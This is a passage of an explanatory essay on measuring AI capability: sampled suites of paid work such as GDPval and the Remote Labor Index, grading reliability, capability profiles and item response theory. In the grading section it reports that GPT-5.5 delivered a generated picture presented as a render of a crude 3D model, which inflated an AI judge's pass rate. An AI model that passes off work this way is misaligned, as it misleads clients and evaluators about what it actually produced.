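How far an ARC-AGI score is from human performance depends heavily on which humans set the standard. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq reported that its system, built on GPT-5.2, scored 75% on version 2's public puzzles. The average human tester scored 60%, while a panel of people together scored 100%.

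ARC-AGI scores have been a poor guide to what AI would do elsewhere. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". In March, every leading model scored below 1% on version 3, and by November Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of a known conjecture may not be the kind of innovation they meant, but nobody could have predicted it from the version 3 scores.

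## Sampling tasks from a defined body of work

ARC-AGI scores predict so little about other tasks partly because its puzzles and games aren't a sample of anything else people do. Test makers who want a score to describe performance at some kind of work can define a population of tasks from that work, such as every project that clients paid for on a freelance site in 2025. They divide the population into groups, draw tasks at random within each group, and weight each group's result by its share of the population. Unlike in adversarial selection, they choose tasks without regard to whether current models fail them.

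Let *w* be a group's share of the work, *p* the model's success rate on the tasks drawn from it, and *n* the number of those tasks. The score and its standard error, which measures how much the score would vary if the makers drew different tasks, are

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

standard error = √(*w*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ + …)

Suppose the work falls into three groups and the makers draw 100 tasks from each:

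| Group | Share of the work | Success rate | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 points |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 points |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 points |

The score is 65%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the 300 tasks were drawn without grouping, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The same model would score 10% on a suite drawn only from group C, the hardest group.

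Now suppose the next model succeeds on 80% of group C but, because of a new weakness, on only 40% of group B. Its overall score is 45 + 12 + 16 = 73%. Group B is now the hardest, so a suite that always tests the hardest group would switch to it and report 40%. Only the change from 65% to 73% compares the two models on the same work, because the earlier 10% and the new 40% come from different groups.

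### Two samples of paid work

Two suites from October 2025 come close to this design, though neither draws tasks at random from a complete list. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. From each sector it takes the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital, for a total of 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modeled on their own work. A typical task asks for a document, spreadsheet or presentation and takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts compare the model's output with a human expert's without being told which is which, and the usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

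Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so a plain average weights occupations equally, however many people work in them. Weighting by total pay, which the team had already calculated to choose the occupations, would bring the score closer to a share of paid work. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, so scores for single occupations are imprecise. If an occupation's true win rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 22 points.

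*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, draws its tasks from completed freelance projects. The researchers defined the market by the 64 job categories on the freelance site Upwork. They bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, added a few dozen projects from elsewhere, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories, including product animations, floor plans and a browser game. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

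The automation rate counts every project equally, but the team also reports results by money. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, which accounted for 1.2% of the total price. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, but the projects Sonnet completed were worth about 50% more than Grok's. A share of the work can reasonably be defined by number of projects, hours worked or money spent, so suite designers should choose one before they see the results.

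Suite designers also have to choose how to group tasks. Grouping by type of work would probably separate easy projects from hard ones better than grouping by how long tasks take people. The evaluator METR relies on longer tasks being harder for AI when it estimates time horizons, and GDPval win rates do fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index is flat or rises slightly with human time. Current models can fail to transcribe music that a professional would transcribe quickly, yet they finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

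### How scores have changed

| Date | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The November score comes from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

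In October 2025, anyone could have said that AI matched professionals on nearly half of digital work or on almost none of it. The suites differ so much because GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, while most Remote Labor Index projects need images, video, audio or 3D models. (Whether such suites measure an ability of their own is a separate question, on which the two tests in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) disagree.)

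Part of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores came from better testing conditions. The first computer-use agents had a default limit of one hour per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their work.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, the standard error is about one point for a score of 2.5% and about three points for 41.3%, so the rise is far too large to be luck. But luck could explain smaller gaps, such as the one-project difference between Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) in Hinchcliffe's figures for November.

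More recent GDPval results use a different scale, Elo ratings. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1866, Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three models are practically tied. Brand and Burnham point out that this version compares models with one another and uses no human work, so it can't show how often a model matches an expert.

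### Work that is hard to package

A test task needs a complete brief, files that the client can share and an output that a grader can judge immediately. Much real work lacks at least one of these. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal information, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork, contact with clients and jobs such as search-engine optimization, whose results take time to appear. Neither suite covers physical tasks, which take up at least a third of US working hours according to estimates in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026).

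Weighting can't correct for a group that has no tasks, but makers can work out how much the missing groups could change a model's score. If a suite covers a share *c* of the work and a model scores *s* on that part, the model's score on all the work lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). A model that scores 65% on two thirds of the work could score anywhere from 43% to 77% on all of it.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This is adversarial selection applied to whole categories, and it lowers scores. If the excluded work made up a tenth of the market and Fable 5 could do 80% of it, including it would have raised July's score from 15.8% to about 22%. Leaving out teamwork and client contact probably raises scores, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

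To test how much detailed prompts help models, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI cut GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the task. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Office assignments often leave out such details, so the main GDPval score probably overstates how well a model would do the same jobs in an office. The problem is smaller for the Remote Labor Index, since freelance projects come with less background anyway. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on such suites would mean people delegate and check more, not that AI could take over whole jobs.

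### Grading by people

When two experts judged the same GDPval output, they agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when only one of them called a tie. Such disagreement pulls extreme scores toward 50%. Suppose one of the two outputs is always truly better, and each grader independently picks the wrong one with the same probability. Agreement of 71% implies that this probability is about 18%. A model that always beat the expert would then win only 82% of comparisons, so a score of 74% may be closer to the top of the scale than it looks. This estimate is rough because it ignores ties and treats every disagreement as a mistake, though some are about taste.

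Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, with three graders judging each of three outputs. Averaging the comparisons makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the pull toward 50%. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so grading one model on the 220 public tasks takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement, mostly because AI rarely succeeded. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Checks by Mazeika and colleagues are better evidence. They re-examined every case that an evaluator had passed, and two of them also graded a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a false rejection rate as high as 5.8%, more than double the best score at the time. The team expects agreement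 to fall as AI's work gets more complex, and suggests using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

AI graders are cheaper, but they can fail on the models that people most want to test. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match the 3.3% pass rate that human evaluators had given four older agents, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models mostly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a grader could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model from which the picture was supposedly rendered. The Center for AI Safety has therefore kept human evaluators for the official scores. OpenAI offers an automated grader for GDPval that agrees with experts 66% of the time,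 but still recommends expert grading.

### Rare, serious failures

In a win rate, a clumsily formatted report and one that recommends fraud count equally as losses. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losing outputs, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so catastrophic outputs were a little under 2% of the total. The average public task would cost $361 in expert time. If each catastrophic output cost $20,000 to put right, the expected damage per task would be about the same as the cost of hiring the expert, unless a reviewer caught the mistake first.

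Rarer failures may not appear in the sample. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, there is an 80% chance that a run of 220 tasks contains none. With 95% confidence, a run without any such mistakes rules out only failure rates above about 1.4%. The Remote Labor Index's scale has three grades, from unacceptable to better than the professional, and doesn't record how much harm an unacceptable project could do. Makers could put high-stakes tasks in a separate group and sample them far more heavily than their share of the work. Weighting each group by its share would keep the overall score correct, and the larger sample would give a better estimate of the rate of serious failures.

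### When scores rise and the work changes

The climb from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that population samples saturate too. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because stronger models could replace the human experts as opponents. The scores would then still distinguish between models, but they would no longer compare models with people. The Remote Labor Index has an Elo rating that fixes human work at 1,000, so models can pass the human level while it stays on the scale. Reaching the ceiling on a representative sample is still informative, because it means a model can do nearly all the work in the population.

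GDPval's tasks also become outdated. More than half rely on research, often on the live web. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks with broken links and about 5% written as if from a date that has now passed. One of these asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

AI also changes how much of each kind of work is left for people. In the worked example, if clients handed four fifths of group A and a third of group B to AI, the three groups would make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the work people still do. The first model's score would fall from 65% to 46% even though the model hadn't changed. If the test's makers kept updating the shares to match the work left for people, the sample would drift toward whatever AI can't do, and the test would become a slow form of adversarial selection. Shares based on everything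 clients buy, including work done by AI, could move in the other direction, for instance if clients order many more product videos once AI makes them cheap.

The Remote Labor Index avoids this drift by keeping the same projects and their original prices. GDPval chose its occupations using pay data from May 2024, and OpenAI plans to add more tasks. Fixed samples keep scores comparable, but they describe a labor market that AI may since have changed. A reasonable compromise is to define the population as of a particular year and keep reporting that series, then start a second one with new shares and tasks every few years.

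## Describing a model by a profile of abilities

A score on a sample of freelance projects estimates how often a model would succeed at similar projects, but it doesn't explain the failures. A model might produce a bad floor plan because it misread the client's sketch, lost track of the measurements or planned the drawing poorly, and each cause would lead to different mistakes on other work. A capability profile is meant to separate these causes by giving the model's level on each ability instead of one total.

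To build a profile, a suite's designers choose a list of abilities, decide which items test each one, measure a stated group of people on the same items, and report the model's level on each ability separately. Matching items to abilities causes the most trouble because few items require only one ability. Some ClockBench questions require arithmetic and geography as well as vision. If the designers count such a question as a test of vision, a model that reads the dial perfectly but uses the wrong time zone will appear to have poor vision.

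### Choosing the abilities

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of lists:

| Kind of list | Typical entries | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Reasoning, memory, perception | Ten to twenty categories, grounded in research on the mind | May miss skills that people lack; unproven link to practical tasks |
| Practical skills | Writing, coding, mathematics | Easy for users to understand; many benchmarks exist | Very long lists that vary with time and culture |
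| Uses in deployment | The tasks customers give to AI | Closest to economic effects | Lags behind events; the value of each task changes |

Lists of practical skills can be very long. O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. Any short selection from them is hard to justify. Lists based on how people actually use AI would tend to leave out a model's weaknesses, because people soon stop giving AI the work it does badly.

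Cognitive abilities look like the best basis for tracking models over several years, because jobs and usage both change in response to AI. Researchers can also derive the abilities from the pattern of models' scores, but the ADeLe Team reports that such studies have found one to three abilities, depending on the models and benchmarks.

### An index of jaggedness

To compare abilities on one scale, Morris and colleagues convert each score into its distance from the human average. Let *x* be the model's score on a task, and μ and σ the average and standard deviation of people's scores. Then

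*z* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x* − μ)/σ)).

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one human standard deviation above average. The limit *C*, for instance 3, prevents a single extreme result from dominating the profile. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the *z*-scores over *N* tasks:

*J* = √(((*z*₁ − *z̄*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *z̄*)²)/*N*),

where *z̄* is their mean. It ranges from 0, for a model equally far above or below people at everything, up to *C*. The change from one generation to the next is Δ*J* = *J*(new) − *J*(old), so a negative value means that the newer model is smoother.

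The worked example uses two Google models and two tests, AIME and version 1 of ARC-AGI. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for US high school students.

| | People: mean | People: SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | *z* | Gemini 3 Pro | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the *z*-scores. It falls by about 0.6, from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the mean *z*-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. The newer model is therefore better on average and more even across the two tasks.

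Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Gemini, and the caution is justified. If the second test were one on which both models scored at the limit of −3, *J* would be about 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would count as more jagged. When one score stays at the limit, any gain in mathematics widens the gap. Clock reading could have been such a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.9% on ClockBench and people scored 89.1%, which puts the model at the limit if the standard deviation among people is below about 23 points.

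Adding more tests of the same kind also changes the index. If a suite had four mathematics tests like AIME and one visual test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* would fall from 1.50 to 1.20, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the model.

The choice of people for the baseline matters just as much. AIME's contestants qualify through an earlier contest, whereas the ARC-AGI baseline comes from ordinary online workers. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME. With them as the baseline, both models would presumably reach the upper limit in mathematics, and *J* would be about 2.0 and 1.3, respectively.

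As models approach full marks on both tests, the index *J* approaches 0.47, no matter how uneven their abilities are beyond what the tests can detect. This is the *J* of a model with perfect scores, whose *z*-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57 because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro already scored 95% on AIME, so part of the apparent smoothing may come from this ceiling effect.

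Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in *J* could be an early sign of safety problems. A rise in one dangerous skill would be easier to see in the *z*-scores, which don't change when someone adds a test of another skill. *J* is a useful summary only if the tasks and human groups stay fixed and scores stay well below the ceiling.

### A profile based on human intelligence theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of data on human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as memory, and many narrower ones, such as remembering the gist of a story. By the paper's definition, an AI counts as AGI if its thinking skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Ten domains contribute up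 to 10 points each to an "AGI Score".

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

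The profile is more informative than the totals because it can help a developer decide what to work on. GPT-5 gained 7 points in reasoning and 6 in mathematics, but neither model could store new information over the long term, which people do all day. A developer couldn't identify that gap from a total of 57%.

Unlike a *z*-score, this scale is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so no later progress in mathematics could raise that part of the score. The cap suits a definition of human-level AI, but it hides how far a model is above people. Hendrycks and colleagues specify many kinds of tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed dataset, and let anyone assess a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. New tests can therefore replace saturated ones, but two assessors may reach different scores for the same model.

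*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) deliberately leaves out several human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares that paper's domains with a standard list of 16 broad abilities and finds that six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, are missing. The list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but *A Definition of AGI* counts them separately, so a model that can't store memories loses more points. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Multiplying the domain scores together would give GPT-5 zero, on the view that a general intelligence can't entirely lack any of these abilities.

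*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the general point. Supporters of this approach can't revise the underlying theory to suit themselves, which is a strength, but they still have to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight and combine the domains. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten faculties and a procedure for testing them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the tests.

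### Rating items by their demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every item on 18 scales instead of assigning it to one ability. Eleven scales cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would take to do it. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

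Each scale runs from 0, for items that don't need the ability, to 5 or more. A classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without her knowledge. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with numbers. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to solve a level-2 item and one in 10,000 a level-5 item. The team used these proportions as a guide when writing the scales but didn't measure them by giving the items to people, so the scales don't supply a human baseline.

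The language model GPT-4o rates the items. For each scale, it gets a description of every level with three examples, reasons about the item, and gives a whole number. Zhou and colleagues used this method to produce 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five members of the team rated 50 items per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. Raters from outside the team would have made the check more convincing.

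To find a model's level on one ability, the researchers:

1. run the model on all the items
2. keep the items on which no other demand exceeds the demand for that ability
3. calculate the success rate at each level of demand
4. fit a curve in which the chance of success at demand *d* is 1/(1 + e^(*s*(*d* − θ)))

Here *s* is the steepness of the curve, and θ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. On natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3. It answered 62% of the 3,785 selected items correctly. If a test maker added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

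That makes the ability estimate more stable than a plain score when the mix of easy and hard items changes, but it doesn't protect against adversarial selection within a level. Suppose a model solves 60% of 1,000 level-4 items, and a filter keeps all 400 failures but only 100 of the 600 successes. The success rate at level 4 falls to 20%, which lowers the fitted ability.

The scales also have too few hard items for the strongest models. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight, so ability estimates above level 5 are partly guesses. They propose a second set of descriptions, from level 5 to 10 and beyond, for items that now get the top rating. The scale could then extend upward as models improve, without changing what old ratings mean.

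### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only each item's 18 ratings and guessability. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random item the model gets right above a random item the model gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average score was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

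A language model trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to unfamiliar material. They worked less well for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study, with the score falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

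These results support the item ratings more directly than they support the profiles. The predictors learned from thousands of each model's right and wrong answers and could combine the ratings in complicated ways rather than just comparing 18 abilities with 18 demands. Zhou and colleagues also found that six scales predict almost as well as the full set. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has 18 separate abilities.

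*Scales++* (2025) describes a way to use the ratings to choose small subsets of test items. The ADeLe Team, which develops Zhou and colleagues' method, used them to compare what the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with what the items demanded. In nine of the benchmarks, the items did not properly cover any ability the makers claimed to test. For example, a benchmark called Civil Service Examination is presented as a test of logical reasoning but also requires a good deal of knowledge. The standard is strict, because a benchmark must cover a wide range of levels to pass, but the results clearly show the problem with labeling items by topic.

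### Profiles for choosing work

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied the approach to jobs. They began with 18 abilities and had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks. The two models' ratings barely agreed for two abilities, so the team dropped those. Many of the other 16 tended to appear in the same items, and the team merged them into eight because it's impossible to tell which ability was responsible for success on such items.

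Prunty and colleagues' model also has to assume how abilities combine within an item. Suppose an item needs two abilities, and the AI is 3 units above the demand on one and 1 unit below it on the other. If a strength can fully make up for a weakness, the chance of success depends on the average margin, +1, and is 73%. If it depends only on the lower margin, −1, it is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise that gives about 42%. These figures leave out a constant that the model adds for every item. They chose the compromise because it best recovered the known abilities of simulated AI systems. But the simulations assumed the same rule, so they can't show that real AI systems work this way.

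The six systems tested, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles with very similar shapes. All were strong on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak on reasoning about objects and how to use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning, with a level of 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

The height of each peak is less certain than the differences between systems. Prunty and colleagues define levels separately for each ability, so level 2 in planning need not be as difficult as level 2 in language. A human baseline on the same items would show which of the low points are also hard for people. The items were also nearly all text, an odd way to test reasoning about objects.

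The team surveyed 410 employees to find out what their work requires. Each chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and remembering procedures ranked near the top for almost every activity. The team combined these weights with the profiles to score each system's suitability for 18 activities.

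Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18, so an employer who had seen only a single overall ranking would have picked the same system every time. In this case, the profile added little to the choice between models. It may be more useful for deciding which activities to try first, but that depends on the uncertain comparisons between abilities. The scores also reflect how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task needs. Planning might carry little weight in a job that still requires more of it than any current model has. Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to find candidates for a trial, not as a prediction of success.

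### Similar profiles, different failures

Models with similar profiles can still fail on different items. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on every item in 16 benchmarks. They estimated that a perfect selector, which always sends an item to the model most likely to solve it, would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model on each benchmark.

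Choosing the best result for each item exaggerates the benefit unless researchers correct for luck. If 21 models each tried an item ten times with a 50% chance of success on each try, the best model's success rate would average about 79%. Fowler and colleagues correct for this with statistical models. Their larger headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, also assumes several tries and a free judge that always recognizes the right answer. Most of the team works at Martian, a company that builds software for choosing between models.

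The 54% is an average of each benchmark's percentage reduction in errors, so benchmarks that are nearly saturated influence it heavily. On one set of C++ programming problems, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, which counts as an 86% reduction in errors. Average accuracy across all the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which is still a substantial gain but removes only about 36% of the errors. On MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 86.4%.

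Prunty and colleagues' six profiles have nearly the same shape, yet Fowler and colleagues' models have quite different weaknesses on individual items, even within one kind of task. The studies used different models and items, but a likely explanation is that eight broad abilities are too coarse to capture many of the differences between models. Medical calculation, for example, requires many formulas, units and clinical facts, and two models with the same reasoning level may know different ones. Publishing the results for each item would let others look for patterns that the chosen abilities miss.

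### Whether human categories fit machines

Categories based on human abilities may not fit a machine's behavior. People who can remember eight digits also tend to do well on other memory tests, so psychologists speak of a single memory ability. But a language model can quote a long document it has been given and still forget the conversation once the session ends. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative for AI and left them out, while the two domains make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

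Prunty and colleagues point out that human tests are also short and that models have probably seen them, or close copies, in training. Models may reach the same result as people in a different way. When writing code, for example, people rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, but a model may depend more on patterns learned from other programs. Morris and colleagues warn that a profile limited to human abilities can miss useful skills that people lack.

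The best defense of these categories is that they only have to help people predict where a model will succeed, even if they don't describe its inner workings. People find "weak at planning" much easier to use than an unnamed statistical factor. Researchers can then test the objection by checking whether the categories help people make those predictions.

The easiest way to start testing a profile is to check its predictions. A profile measured on one set of items should predict success on new items better than either a profile based on arbitrary categories or the model's total score combined with a single rating of each item's overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they don't settle which categories are right. The ADeLe Team itself reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers then build and test a predictive model. If several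 lists of abilities predict equally well, their success can't show that any one of them matches how machines work.

Experiments that change one demand at a time would provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers could describe the angles of a clock's hands to a model in words. If the model then tells the time correctly, its weakness was in seeing the hands, and it should also improve on other visual tasks when the images are described in words. OpenAI came close to this design when it let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored much higher, which suggests that a good part of the difficulty was in remembering rather than in learning the games.

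The categories should also remain valid for a new generation of models. If better training in planning raises scores on most items that need planning and on few that don't, "planning" is a useful category for machines as well as people. If the gains are scattered across unrelated items, the suite's designers should change the categories, even if they work well for people.

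## Putting old and new tests on one scale

Old models score near zero on new tests, and new models score near 100% on old ones, so a test that suits one generation is a poor measure of the other. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, addresses this by estimating each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. Researchers can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two share no tests, as long as other models or items link the tests they took.

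### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model gives the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly as

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below solves it 27%. With a discrimination of 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two models much better. Zhou and colleagues used ability curves of the same shape, but took each item's difficulty from GPT-4o's ratings instead of estimating it from the test takers' answers.

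Solving the formula for ability turns a success rate into a distance on the scale:

θ − *b* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*))/*a*.

With a discrimination of 1, a 50% success rate means that ability equals difficulty, a 90% rate means that ability is 2.20 units higher, and a 99% rate means that it is 4.60 units higher. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave these distances, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. As a result, two tests that researchers analyze separately have unrelated zero points.

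### Linking through shared items or shared models

Exam boards usually link two versions of a test by keeping some items, called anchor items, in both. Suppose last year's models solved 70% of the anchors and this year's solve 85%. With a discrimination of 1 and anchors of similar difficulty, last year's models were 0.85 units above the anchors and this year's are 1.73 units above, a gain of about 0.9. If this year's models solve half of the new items, those items are 1.73 units harder than the anchors. Last year's models, which were never tested on the new items, should solve about 29% of them.

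AI researchers can also link two tests by giving both to the same model, even if the tests have no items in common. They can give a new test to last year's model for as long as its developer keeps it available, and the model will be the same as when it took the old test. Schools can't do this with last year's pupils, who have since learned and forgotten things.

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one. If we treat each test as a single item with a discrimination of 1, the model's ability is 2.20 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.39 units below the new test's, so the new test is 3.58 units harder. A successor then scores 60% on the new test. Its ability is 0.41 units above the new test's difficulty and 3.99 units above the old test's, so it should score about 98% on the old test.

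| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 20% |
| Successor, as the single scale predicts | 98% | 60% |
| Successor, if it improved only at the new skill | 90% | 60% |

Scores near the ceiling make a poor link between two tests. On a test with 100 items, one more correct answer moves the ability estimate by 0.04 units when the model is at 50%, but by 0.7 units when it goes from 98% to 99%. Several models with middling scores on both tests give a much steadier link, for the same reason that items near a model's level are the most informative about it.

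### When one scale fails

If the successor stays at 90% on the old test, a single scale doesn't work. Its gain is 1.79 units on the new test and zero on the old one, so no single value of θ fits both scores. The successor has improved only at something the new test requires and the old one doesn't, such as reading images. A compromise of 0.9 units would describe neither skill, so the suite's designers should report the two separately.

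The failure also affects the estimated difficulties. The new test is estimated to be 3.58 units harder than the old one when the first model links them, but only 1.79 units harder when its successor does. A common scale needs measurement invariance, which means that test takers of equal ability have the same chance of solving an item, whether they are people or machines, old models or new ones. Researchers check this by comparing groups at the same overall ability and looking for items that one group solves more often.

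A score can also stall because the answer key contains errors. If 10% of the old test's answers are keyed wrong, 90% may be the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. In that case the first model had already reached the maximum, and 3.58 units is only a lower limit on the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation, since a model with a true success rate of 98% would almost never score as low as 90% on 100 items.

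An item's difficulty can also drift while its wording stays the same, most obviously when the item leaks into training data. Suppose this year's models are no more able than last year's but have memorized enough anchors to raise their score on them from 70% to 85%. The link would then show a gain of 0.9 units that never happened. If the same models solve half of the new items, the true difficulty of those items is 0.85 units above the anchors, but the link would place them 0.9 units higher than that.

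A few leaked anchors stand out because they become easier by much more than the rest, so the test's makers can drop them and recompute the link. If all the anchors leaked together, comparing them with one another doesn't reveal the leak. Running last year's models on the new items would expose it, because those models would solve about 50% of the items rather than the predicted 29%.

### Epoch AI's index

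Epoch AI applies this kind of linking to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so most of the links run through models tested on several benchmarks. The paper leaves out models with three scores or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, run under consistent conditions, and others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models.

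The fitted formula is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

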